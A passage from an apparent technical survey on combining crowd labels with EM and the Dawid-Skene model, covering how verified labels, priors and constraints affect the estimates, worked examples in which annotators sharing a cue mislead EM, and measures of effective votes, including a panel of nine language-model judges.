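Starting from verified labels also made some results worse. CATD lost 1.2 points on document relevance. In the fifth dataset, where annotators rated the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, the average error rose from 16.4 to 18.0 for CATD and from 13.9 to 17.3 for PM. Averaging the answers gave an error of 12.0. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a poor start can lead an iterative method to a bad local optimum. Twenty answers are a weak basis for some of these starts, because a task with four classes requires estimating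 the 12 free numbers of a confusion matrix from them.

The simulated tests probably overstate the benefit of starting from verified labels. Many annotators answered only a few tasks, and for someone with five answers, 20 draws only repeat those five. The starting score is then close to the annotator's exact accuracy on the items the method has to label, which no real qualification test provides. On the tweets, the only dataset with a real test, no method gained more than 0.06 points.

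### Why the start often makes no difference

Zheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of answers per item. Each tweet has 20 answers, which is enough to estimate workers' reliability from the crowd labels alone. Each product pair has only three, so a good starting estimate still helps.

A simple calculation shows how the crowd labels override the starting estimate. Suppose there are two equally common classes, every annotator is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. EM estimates one accuracy per annotator and starts from a poor guess of 60% for everyone. With unlimited items, the estimated accuracy changes as follows.

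| Answers per item | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 66% | 72% | 77% | 80% |
| 20 | 60% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

With 20 answers per item, a poor starting guess has almost no effect after one round. Even a weak weighting of 20 votes identifies most true labels, and comparing the annotators with those labels gives a nearly correct estimate of their accuracy. With three answers per item, the correction takes longer but reaches the same result.

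When each item has only one answer, the starting point determines EM's result. If EM starts with an accuracy of 60% for an annotator, it gives each of their answers a 0.6 probability of being correct, and averaging those probabilities gives 60% again. Any other starting accuracy would also reproduce itself. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) points out that the majority vote, the usual starting point, is then just the single label, so EM estimates that every annotator is perfect. Starting from verified labels would be a real improvement here, because the crowd labels cannot provide the same information. The paper instead compares annotators with the predictions of a classifier, which can learn from similar items labelled by other people.

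A test of 20 verified tasks also gives less information about annotators than a dataset with many answers. In the tweet dataset, annotators gave 235 answers each on average. For an annotator with the average accuracy of 79%, a score from 20 tasks has a standard error of 9 percentage points. With 235 tasks, the standard error would be 2.7 points if the true labels were known, and even majority vote gets 93% of the labels right on this dataset. Starting from verified labels therefore replaces a good estimate with a rougher one, which EM then corrects.

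The number of answers per item can't be the whole explanation, though. Dawid-Skene gained more on the websites, with 8.4 answers each, than on the documents, with 4.9. The calculation also suggests that three answers per item are enough to remove the influence of the starting point if there are many items and the model is correct. A lasting effect needs another cause, such as annotators with very few answers or a likelihood with several local optima. The five datasets differ in all these respects, so they cannot show which matters most.

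### How good does a start have to be?

Zhang and colleagues showed that one can calculate a start from the crowd labels themselves, using how often annotators agree. The idea is easiest to see with two classes and a single accuracy per annotator. If annotators $a$ and $b$ have accuracies $p_a$ and $p_b$ and make independent mistakes, the rate $g_{ab}$ at which they agree satisfies

$$N_{ab}=\tfrac12\left(g_{ab}-\tfrac12\right)=\left(p_a-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_b-\tfrac12\right).$$

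One such equation has two unknowns, but three annotators give three equations with three unknowns, and

$$p_a=\tfrac12+\sqrt{\frac{N_{ab}\,N_{ac}}{N_{bc}}}.$$

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then the three values of $N$ are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, and A's accuracy is 0.5 + √(0.12 × 0.08 / 0.06) = 0.9, or 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. This calculation needs no verified labels if we assume that annotators are better than chance on average. Without that assumption, accuracies of 10% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C would fit the agreement rates equally well.

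To estimate full confusion matrices, Zhang and colleagues compare the answers of their three groups of annotators, two and three groups at a time. They then use tensor decomposition, which splits a three-way table into simple components, to recover each group's average confusion matrix. From these averages, they calculate each annotator's own matrix. Ordinary EM then starts from these spectral estimates.

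They prove that if every entry of the starting confusion matrices is within a fixed distance of its true value, and there are enough annotators and items, one round of EM labels every item correctly with high probability. That round also estimates the confusion matrices about as precisely as any method could. The starting matrices can be crude in the sense that they do not have to become more accurate as the dataset grows.

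However, the distance in the proof is small, about one percentage point for annotators who label everything and are right 80% of the time in both classes. A 20-task test of such annotators has a standard error of 9 points, so it would almost never come that close for every annotator. The proof also requires a large number of items for the spectral start, because that number grows with the fifth power of the number of classes.

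In practice, EM also works from much worse starting estimates. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, 100 annotators each labelled about a fifth of 1,000 items, and their chance of recognising each class ranged from 30% to 90%. Majority vote got 18.85% of the items wrong. EM got 7.65% wrong when started from majority vote and 7.64% wrong with the spectral start. On five real datasets, the results from the two starts differed by at most about one percentage point, and majority vote was the slightly better start on two of them.

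Gao and colleagues explain why one round can be enough. The E-step would be the best possible way to combine the answers if the confusion matrices were known. They prove that when the matrices are estimated accurately enough, the error rate still shrinks as fast with the number of annotators as it would with the true matrices.

This theory still does not fully explain why majority vote works well as a start. Lu and Zhou (2016) observe in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and Its Variants* that earlier proofs needed an accurate start and covered only one round, while in experiments further rounds kept repairing poor starts. They analyse a simpler relative of EM that assigns each item entirely to one class in every round. They prove that for two well-separated, symmetric clusters of data points, the starting labels only have to be slightly better than guesses. The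 requirement is stricter with more clusters, and they construct an example in which the procedure may fail when about half of a cluster starts with the wrong label. They also prove that the error of their version for crowd labels, which starts from majority vote, shrinks exponentially as the annotators' answers separate the classes more clearly.

The strongest theoretical case for verified labels is that they can guarantee a start in the right region. *HERO* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating generative models with the help of past annotations, proves that with enough verified items, a start calculated from them is close enough to the right maximum for EM to reach it. EM without verified labels has no such guarantee, but it still did well on the datasets of Zhang and colleagues.

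*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reports that its EM algorithm, started from majority vote, sometimes reaches a local optimum instead of the solution with the highest likelihood. A common remedy is to run EM from many random starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. In *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019), a simpler start, which assumes that every annotator is almost always right, gave a higher likelihood on held-out data than the best of 30 random starts.

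These alternatives need no expert time, so verified labels are seldom worth collecting just to start EM when each item has several answers and Dawid-Skene describes the annotators well. If many annotators share a bias, the solution with the highest likelihood can be wrong, and EM may reach it even from a correct starting point.

### Keeping the verified labels in the estimation

Clamping lets verified labels influence every round of the estimation. In their second test, Zheng and colleagues chose up to half of the tasks at random, held them at their true answers and measured accuracy on the remaining tasks only. Accuracy generally rose with the share of verified tasks, but only a few methods, such as ZC and CATD, improved much. On the tweets, accuracy did not improve significantly even with 500 of the 1,000 verified. For the numerical ratings of emotion, the error fell slightly.

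Zheng and colleagues attribute the weak response to local optima. For the tweets, they also offer the simpler explanation that the estimates were already good. With half of the tasks verified, a method has plenty of reliable evidence about most annotators. If it still labels the other half no better, the remaining mistakes probably have little to do with misjudging who is reliable. They may come from tweets that most annotators misread, and weighting the annotators better cannot always fix those mistakes.

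Clamping has another limitation when the number of verified labels is more realistic. Suppose an annotator has labelled 1,000 items, 50 of which have verified labels. The annotator was right on 35 of those 50 (70%) but agrees with EM's current labels on 855 of the other 950 (90%). The table shows how the next M-step would estimate the annotator's accuracy under different ways of using the verified labels.

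| Use of the 50 verified labels | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage estimate | 35 / 50 | 70% |
| Clamping, each verified label counted once | (35 + 855) / 1,000 | 89% |
| Clamping, each verified label counted 10 times | (350 + 855) / 1,450 | 83% |
| Clamping, each verified label counted 19 times | (665 + 855) / 1,900 | 80% |

Initialising starts the estimate at 70% but then treats the 50 verified items like any others. If the annotator also agrees with EM's labels on 90% of those 50, the estimate rises to 90%. Clamping lowers it by only one point. An annotator who was right 90% of the time would make about five mistakes on 50 items, and 15 would be extremely unlikely. The verified labels are therefore strong evidence that something is wrong with EM's labels, but they hardly affect the estimate because they are only 5% of the total. The two scores are worth comparing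 before they are combined, because the combined figure hides the disagreement.

The 5% applies to an annotator who labelled every item. If all annotators answer the same 50 verified items, verified labels determine half of the estimate for someone who labelled 100 items in total. Clamping therefore has the most influence on annotators with few answers, who are also the hardest to assess by running EM on the crowd labels.

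Counting each verified label several times gives the expert more influence, but it did not improve accuracy in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Repeating labels adds no information. A score of 70% from 50 items has a standard error of 6.5 points even if each label is counted 19 times, and a large factor makes the estimate follow that sampling error too. Verified labels can show how poor an annotator is, but they do not make the annotator's answers more informative. The same study found that when a model accepted correct and incorrect items at similar rates, verified labels improved the estimated share of correct items but not the labels of individual ones.

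### Priors and constraints

A Bayesian prior expresses what one believes about an annotator before seeing the crowd labels. For a confusion matrix, the usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which works much like smoothing by adding imaginary answers in every M-step. If those answers are the annotator's results on a verified test, the M-step is the same as if the test items had been added to the dataset and clamped, except that clamped items would also affect the estimated class shares. Unlike starting values, a prior remains part of the calculation in every round, although its influence shrinks as real answers accumulate.

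The more imaginary answers a prior adds, the more it affects the estimate. *Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Constraints* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2020) uses a weak prior in most of its experiments, equivalent in a two-class task to two correct answers and one wrong answer per class. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, uses 50 imaginary correct answers for its in-house experts. Suppose an expert's answers match the estimated label on 60 of 100 items in a class. The weak prior leaves the expert's estimated accuracy at 60%, while the strong one raises it to 73%. The strong prior is useful if the experts really are better than the crowd, but the 50 answers are based on trust in the experts rather than a measurement of their accuracy.

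For its other annotators, *VGGSounder* starts each confusion matrix from the annotator's errors on verified items and also clamps those items to their verified labels. Clamping makes the starting values less important here, because every M-step uses the verified items again.

A prior can also describe annotators in general. *SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013), a benchmark for methods of combining crowd labels, distinguishes between light and full supervision. With light supervision, the verified labels are used only to set a prior on the class shares and on the reliability of a typical annotator. With full supervision, the verified labels replace the estimated ones. Light supervision needs fewer verified labels because it pools all annotators, but its prior does not distinguish good annotators from bad ones.

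Sometimes an expert can say whether two items belong to the same class without knowing which class it is. In the product example, someone may know that two listings come from the same warehouse shelf. Traganitis and Giannakis turn such knowledge into "must-link" and "cannot-link" constraints. In each round, the more probable a class currently is for one item, the more a must-link constraint raises the probability of that class for the other. For example, suppose an item is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, and its partner has a 90% probability of belonging to the first. With a constraint strength of 2, the item's probability of belonging to the first class rises to 83%.

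They compared these constraints with clamped labels on four datasets. Both methods started from an estimate made without verified information, so any improvement came from keeping that information in the procedure, not from a better start. Results improved with more labels or constraints, although part of the gain from clamping is automatic if the score includes the clamped items. Verified labels helped more than the same number of pairwise constraints when there were more than two classes. On the two datasets with two classes, the constraints did about as well as the labels on one and better on the other.

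Unlike clamped labels, pairwise constraints alone cannot show which class is which, because every must-link and cannot-link constraint still holds if we swap the names of two classes throughout. A must-link constraint also holds when both items have the same wrong label, so if most annotators mislabel both items in the same way, the constraint makes EM more confident in the wrong label. Clamping either item to its true class would count against that label.

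## Why can a correct start still end in the majority's mistake?

Suppose ten annotators all label the same comments as abusive or harmless, and both classes are equally common. Four of them read carefully, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. The other six mostly label a comment abusive if it contains a swear word and harmless if it doesn't. This rule is right for 80% of the comments in each class, and each of the six follows it 95% of the time, so each of them is right 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% of the time. Real annotators also share confusions. Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, found that 61% of the annotators of one image dataset had mistaken streets for "inside city".

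EM now starts from the true accuracies of all ten annotators. No set of verified labels could provide a better start, because even with expert-verified labels for every comment, the M-step would calculate exactly these accuracies.

### Three rounds of EM

To keep the arithmetic short, let the model have one accuracy per annotator, and let the E-step give each comment a definite label instead of a probability (a "hard" label). Each round then uses two formulas:

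$$w_j=\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j},\qquad p_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_{ij}=\hat y_i]$$

The weight $w_j$ is the log-odds of annotator $j$'s estimated accuracy $p_j$, and each comment gets the label $\hat y_i$ with the larger total weight. The new estimate of $p_j$ is the share of comments on which the annotator agrees with those labels. We assume there are enough comments to make sampling error negligible.

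The contested items are the 20% of comments where the cue is wrong. On these comments, the six mostly give one answer and the four mostly give the other.

In the first round, a careful annotator has a weight of 2.20 and a cue-follower has a weight of 1.21. If all four careful annotators oppose all six cue-followers, they win by 8.79 to 7.25. If one of the four makes a mistake, that annotator's weight counts against the other three, who are left with a net weight of 4.39 and usually lose. EM labels about 67% of the contested items correctly, and nearly all of the other items.

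The M-step then compares each annotator's answers with these labels. A careful annotator agrees with 90% of the labels on ordinary items but only 76% on contested ones, because EM mislabeled a third of the contested items, so the annotator's estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 87.2%. The six agree with 95% of the labels on ordinary items and 36% on contested ones, so their estimated accuracy rises from 77% to 83.1%.

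These small changes are enough to reverse the decisive vote. The weights are now 1.92 and 1.59, so the four votes total 7.69 and the six total 9.57. That split occurs on 48% of the contested items, and EM relabels all of them at once.

| Round | Weight of each careful annotator | Weight of each cue-follower | Contested items right | All items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.21 | 67% | 93% |
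| 2 | 1.92 | 1.59 | 18% | 84% |
| 3 | 1.24 | 2.55 | 0.2% | 80% |

A fourth round produces the same labels as the third, so EM has converged. It finally estimates an accuracy of 95% for the six annotators whose true accuracy is 77%, and 74% for the four whose true accuracy is 90%.

Ordinary EM, which uses probabilities, also adopts the cue by the third round, after weights of 1.80 and 1.68 in the first. Ignoring the six annotators completely at the start delays the collapse by only one round, because the first M-step gives them a weight again.

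A two-stage estimate keeps the true accuracies fixed, so it stops at the first row of the table and gets 93% of all items right. Using only the four careful annotators' labels, with ties settled by a coin toss, gets 97% right. EM run to the end gets 80%, worse than the 82% of a simple majority vote.

### One opinion counted six times

The two-stage estimate uses ten annotators and the correct accuracy for each, yet it does worse than using four of them alone. This happens because it adds up the annotators' weights, which is valid only if they err independently.

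When all six cue-followers call a comment abusive, the formula adds six weights of 1.21, as if each person had judged the comment independently. The total of 7.25 corresponds to odds of about 1,400 to 1. But their agreement shows little more than that the comment contains a swear word. That cue is right four times out of five, so the true odds are 4 to 1, a weight of 1.39.

The cue would help if it were counted only once. It could settle the comments on which the careful annotators split two against two, and accuracy would rise from 97% to almost 99%.

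The error can be even larger than in this example. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three annotators, two of them strongly correlated, whose individual error rates are known exactly (*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*). For one combination of answers, a rule that assumes independence gives the positive class a probability of 97%, when the correct probability is 4%. That combination breaks the usual pattern of agreement and occurs about 25 times as often in the negative class as in the positive one, which cannot be seen from the three individual error rates.

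A larger crowd doesn't necessarily help either. The same paper proves that even when every judge is better than chance, the error of the independence rule may never fall to zero, however many judges vote. This happens when the judges sometimes settle on the wrong answer together. If half of all items are positive and the judges collectively misjudge a fifth of those, the error stays near 10%. In the paper's construction, a lopsided vote in either direction is a sign of a positive item, so a rule that accounts for how the judges depend on each other can still become perfect. That remedy is specific to the construction, but a larger crowd also fails to correct mistakes caused by the swear-word cue. Adding more people who follow the cue only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

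### What the likelihood measures

Overcounting explains the errors in the first round, but not why EM then moves away from correct accuracies. EM does so because it searches for the accuracies that make the observed answers most probable under its model. That model assumes independence, and under that assumption the true accuracies fit the answers poorly.

Agreement between pairs of annotators shows this. If two annotators have accuracies $p$ and $q$ and err independently, they agree with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. The table compares this prediction with how often they actually agree.

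| Pair of annotators | Number of pairs | Actual agreement | Predicted from the true accuracies | Predicted from EM's final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cue-followers | 15 | 90.5% | 64.6% | 90.5% |
| Two careful annotators | 6 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 61.5% |
| One of each | 24 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |

Two people who are each 77% accurate and err independently should not agree nine times out of ten. The model has no parameter for a shared cue, so it can account for so much agreement only by making both people very accurate, as EM's final estimates do. Those estimates fit fewer pairs badly than the true accuracies do: the six careful pairs, compared with fifteen.

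The full likelihood, which uses all ten answers together, also favors the wrong solution. Each comment multiplies the likelihood of EM's final estimates, relative to that of the true accuracies, by about 2.3 on average. After 20 comments, the ratio is roughly fifteen million to one. Collecting more crowd labels therefore increases the wrong solution's advantage.

The starting point can determine which maximum of the likelihood EM reaches, but it cannot move or create one. In this example, EM moves away from the true accuracies in the first round, and each round raises the likelihood, so the true accuracies are not even a local maximum.

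Dawid-Skene has two hidden classes here, but the data contain four kinds of comment: abusive or harmless, each with a cue that is right or wrong. *Unsupervised spectral-band feature identification for optimal process discrimination* (2022) discusses mixtures with too few components, where EM converges to the model whose predicted data are closest to the real data, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and not to the true parameters. *AGORA* (2026), which combines scores from language-model judges, makes a similar point about using Dawid-Skene to sort items into classes when their quality varies continuously. Dawid-Skene then approaches the value that maximises the likelihood, which is generally not the value that maximises the accuracy of the scores.

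Good starting values can still help. *Designing Statistical Language Learners* cites Merialdo (1994), who used EM to train a program that marks words as nouns, verbs and so on. Accuracy settled at 86.6% from a uniform start and at 92.6% from a start based on 100 labelled sentences. But a model trained entirely on labelled text reached 97.0%.

Changing the model does move the maximum. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted a model that allows for dependence between judges, without using any verified labels. With six language models as judges, this model got 90% of relevance judgements right, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumes independence. The figures were 79% and 72% for toxic comments, and 68% and 61% for summaries.

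### Experts on different items

The model can be wrong even without a shared cue. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, prove that Dawid-Skene can also do worse than majority vote when annotators know about different things.

In their example, half of the annotators are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones. The other half guess on common items and are right 80% of the time on rare ones. Only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ items are rare. Mistakes are independent within each type of item.

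Because rare items are so few, the specialists in them look like guessers overall, and Dawid-Skene gives them almost no weight. It then labels the rare items by the votes of people who are guessing on them. Gao and Zhou prove that, for large enough crowds and datasets and with many more items than annotators, EM's error rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{8\sqrt m}$$

with a probability of at least 0.3. For a million items that is 125 wrong labels, and hiring more annotators does not lower the bound.

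Majority vote gives every annotator the same weight, so on each item the half who know something outvote the half who are guessing. With $n$ annotators, the vote's error rate is at most $e^{-n/25}$ with probability at least $1-e^{-n/200}$. With a thousand annotators, it would label all million items correctly with probability above 99%.

The theorem describes how fast errors disappear. It does not predict a collapse like that of the ten annotators, because the rare items are a tiny part of the dataset. Gao and Zhou also give the opposite case, in which the model is correct, a few annotators are perfect experts, and everyone else guesses. Majority vote then approaches chance accuracy when there are far fewer than $\sqrt n$ experts, while the error of Dawid-Skene still shrinks exponentially with the number of experts. Equal weights protect against a wrong model, but they ignore differences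 in annotator accuracy that a correct model could learn.

Verified labels would not help much in the example with two kinds of expertise if they were used only to estimate one overall accuracy per annotator. A specialist in rare items has an overall accuracy close to 50%, so a two-stage estimate would give that specialist almost no weight, as EM does. Each annotator would need a separate accuracy estimate for each type of item.

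### Why scores from verified items hold up better

With a shared cue, the two-stage estimate is far from perfect, but it does not collapse. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) explains the difference by splitting the task into learning the annotators' error rates and then inferring the labels from them. A wrong model distorts both steps when the data are unlabelled, but only the inference when there are verified labels, because counting an annotator's mistakes on verified items requires no assumption about the other annotators.

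The best possible use of the ten annotators' answers gets almost 99% of the items right. Wrongly assuming independence when adding up the votes lowers this to 93%, and learning the accuracies under the same assumption lowers it to 80%. Similarly, in Liu, Steyvers and Ihler's numerical example, the two-stage estimator performed better than the joint one when the model left out the annotators' biases.

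The two-stage estimate is less reliable when the verified set is small, because the scores of annotators who share a cue rise and fall together. The cue has about a one in five chance of being right on 43 or more of 50 verified comments. When that happens, the six annotators who share it score high enough to outvote the careful annotators on most contested items, even if the careful annotators score their true 90%. With 200 verified comments, the chance of an equivalent result is less than one in 20. Estimating each annotator's standard error separately would hide this risk, because it treats the six scores as independent.

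Verified labels can also help less on a real panel than on the invented one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, Dawid-Skene got 70.7% right and majority vote 72.0%. Weights based on verified accuracies got only 72.2%, even though Kohli estimated the weights from four fifths of the items at a time. Nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

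Dawid-Skene's loss of 1.3 points here is much smaller than in the ten-annotator example, and on another of Kohli's four datasets it beat majority vote by 0.8 points. The gain from verified weights is also tiny. All nine models had error rates between 28% and 36%, so there was no clearly better group for the weights to favor.

### Where the outcome flips

Clamping, unlike initialising, keeps the verified labels in every round. Suppose an expert has verified 50 of 1,000 comments, and these 50 are typical of the rest and make up 5% of each annotator's score.

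That is far too little. EM again starts from the true accuracies and again ends up labeling almost all the unverified contested items wrongly, after four rounds instead of three. Its estimate for the six is 94% instead of 95%.

If each verified comment counts 22 times, EM still ends with only about 2% of the contested items right. At 23 times, the collapse stops in the first round, and EM keeps the 67% it started with. The verified comments then supply about 55% of the total weight, so expert labels have to outweigh crowd labels when EM scores the annotators. Even then, EM does no better than the two-stage estimate.

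At this weight, the starting point matters. If EM starts from majority vote with the same 50 comments counted 23 times, it ends with about 2% of the contested items right. Each comment would have to count more than 100 times for EM to escape from that start. A correct start puts EM near the right solution, and a heavy weight keeps it there. However, as the previous section explained, such a weight also makes the estimate follow the sampling error of 50 items.

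The weight each verified label needs grows with the dataset. For 10,000 comments, each of the 50 verified ones would have to count about 230 times. *Towards well-specified semi-supervised model-based classifiers via structural adaptation* (2017) describes the limiting case: with a fixed number of labelled items and unlimited unlabelled ones, a wrong model can, at worst, perform as if it had no labels. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo show in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks* that adding unlabelled data can increase a classifier's error even where adding labelled data would reduce it. *On Measuring and Quantifying Performance* (2017) reports that EM often deteriorates severely in this way, typically because the model is wrong.

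Medical statisticians have found that verified cases can be much more effective than this. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated five imperfect tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis and kept the verified patients in the likelihood. The hardest setting had 250 patients, 8% of them infected, and tests that tended to err together. With no verified patients, the estimated sensitivities in that setting were off by up to 0.4 on average. Verifying 20% of the patients reduced the largest of these biases to about 0.1. A National Institutes of Health summary of work by Albert and Dodd also reports that a small percentage of verified cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence between tests.

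In the ten-annotator example, clamping 200 of the 1,000 comments would still leave the six annotators who mostly copy the same cue with an estimated accuracy of 91%. The result probably differs from the medical simulation because the annotators' shared cue produces a complete alternative set of labels that EM can fit, whereas the dependence in the simulation came from variation among patients that affected all five tests. Both medical results also concern the tests' error rates, and estimating those more accurately does not guarantee a correct label for each patient.

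The size of the biased group matters as much as the weight of the verified labels. With five cue-followers against the four careful annotators, and no clamping, EM still settles on the cue's answers, though more slowly. With four cue-followers, it gets 71% of the contested items and 94% of all items right. With three, the careful annotators can outvote the cue-followers even when one of the four slips, and EM gets 95% of the contested items and almost 99% of all items right.

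Those figures are for hard labels. With four careful annotators, ordinary EM converges to the cue even when there are only four cue-followers, and stays at the truth only when there are three. A biased group can therefore determine the result without being a majority. Two cue-followers agree on 90.5% of items and two careful annotators on 82%, so when the groups are the same size, treating the cue as the truth gives a higher likelihood.

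## How often do annotators make the same mistakes?

In the ten-annotator example, the vote was wrong because six people followed the same cue but were counted as six independent opinions. How many independent opinions a group provides depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated, which researchers can measure wherever they have true labels.

### Effective votes

Score each annotator 1 for every item they get wrong and 0 for every item they get right, then calculate the correlation between each pair of annotators. If the average correlation is $\rho$, the number of effective votes from $n$ annotators is

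$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

This is the number of independent annotators whose average would be as stable as the actual group's. Kohli takes the formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$, so correlation limits it however many annotators are hired.

| Average correlation of errors | Effective votes from nine annotators | Ceiling for any number of annotators |
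|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between annotators' errors, which would be easy to overlook in a single pair, reduces a panel of nine to the equivalent of about five independent votes.

In the ten-annotator example, the errors of any two cue-followers have a correlation of 0.73, so the six cue-followers are worth 1.3 effective votes. The average correlation over all pairs in the group of ten is 0.24, which gives 3.1 effective votes. But the four careful annotators err independently, so they alone are worth four. The formula assumes that all votes have equal weight and that all pairs are about equally correlated. A low number can therefore mean that a few independent annotators are outnumbered by others who tend to make the same mistakes, and removing some of those others can raise it.

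### Which errors more annotators can reduce

Effective votes describe how much a panel's average varies. The average can also be wrong in the same direction every time. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, separate these parts for numerical estimates. The expected squared error of the average of $k$ annotators is

$$\underbrace{\mu^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\gamma V}_{\text{correlation floor}}+\underbrace{\frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}}_{\text{reducible variance}},$$

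where $\mu$ is the annotators' average bias, $V$ is the variance of one annotator's remaining error, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between the remaining errors of two annotators. The last two terms add up to $V$ divided by the number of effective votes.

Their annotators estimated what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. Suppose the estimates are 10 points too low on average, and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.3 between annotators.

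| Annotators | Squared bias | Correlation floor | Reducible variance | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 280 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 120 | 56 | 16.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 120 | 28 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | 14.9 |

Adding annotators reduces only the third part. Recruiting people who make different mistakes can lower the correlation floor. Removing the bias requires information from outside the panel, as with the students who all guessed prices too low.

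The experiment by Amin and colleagues followed this pattern. They compared estimates for 120 comments with the direct answers of at least 50 members of each group. A human panel's error fell quickly with the first few annotators and then levelled off, although the largest panel had only ten. Averaging repeated answers from one language model improved the estimate only modestly because the answers hardly varied. A single answer from a model was still about as accurate as the average of three to five direct answers from group members, so a source can be accurate even if repeating it helps little.

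A related split in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) suggests that annotators' mistakes overlap because some items are hard for everyone. The paper divides an annotator's error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and noise that changes from one session to the next. Asking the same person again averages out only the session noise. Asking other people also averages out their individual tendencies, but not the item's difficulty, because everyone sees the same blurred photograph or ambiguous sentence.

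### People who confuse the same classes

Annotators shared other confusions besides mistaking streets for "inside city". Chu and colleagues found that 44% of annotators in the same image dataset, LabelMe, had labelled open country as forest. In a music dataset, 64% had labelled metal as rock and 39% had labelled disco as pop. These are percentages of annotators, so they don't show how often each person made the mistake or whether different people made it on the same items.

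Under Dawid-Skene, two annotators can have identical confusion matrices and still err independently, as long as they confuse metal with rock on different songs. The model fails when particular items lead many people to make the same mistake. For example, a bird that is tiny in the photograph may look like an aeroplane to everybody.

The model by Chu and colleagues allows for this by mixing two confusion matrices:

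$$\Pr(x_{ij}=l\mid y_i=k)=\omega_{ij}\,\pi^{\text{shared}}_{kl}+(1-\omega_{ij})\,\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$$

All annotators share the matrix $\pi^{\text{shared}}$, and each also has a personal matrix $\pi^{(j)}$. The weight $\omega_{ij}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ labels item $i$ according to the shared matrix. A small neural network calculates this weight from the item's features and the annotator's identity, so it can be high for every annotator on a difficult image. The researchers train the classifier and both kinds of matrix together on the crowd labels. They use no verified labels for training, but set aside some LabelMe images with known classes for validation.

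LabelMe has 1,000 training images with an average of 2.5 crowd labels each, and the music dataset has 700 training clips with an average of 4.2. A classifier trained with only individual confusion matrices got 83.3% of test images and 81.5% of test songs right. Adding the shared matrix raised accuracy to 87.1% and 84.1%. The gain was largest where the annotators shared a confusion. On images of open country, accuracy was 67%, compared with 54% for the best competing method.

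The model beat the best competitor on each dataset by only about two points overall, and most of that lead came from a term in the training objective that pushes the shared and personal matrices apart. Without that term, the lead shrank to 0.4 points on images and 0.2 on music. Crowd labels alone apparently do little to help the model separate common mistakes from personal ones. The extra matrix did not significantly improve results in simulations with no shared confusions.

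Those results date from 2021. *Understanding the Essence* (2025) replaces the single shared matrix with a set of prototype matrices and describes each annotator by a distribution over them, to help with annotators who label too few items for a reliable matrix of their own. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training on crowd labels across six datasets. Some improved the F1 score over majority vote, but none significantly improved both F1 and calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match the actual error rates. The methods with the best F1 scores seemed to be poorly calibrated, which is a problem if a project uses those probabilities to decide which items an expert should check.

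### Nine language models, two votes

Kohli's panel, from May 2026, had nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, from seven developers. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations, and in RewardBench, which of two answers to a prompt is better. RewardBench has fixed correct answers. For the other three datasets, the majority answer of 100 people was treated as correct.

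| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote right | Best single model right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

If two models were each wrong on 32% of items, about the average on MNLI, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10% of items. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, both would be wrong on 19%.

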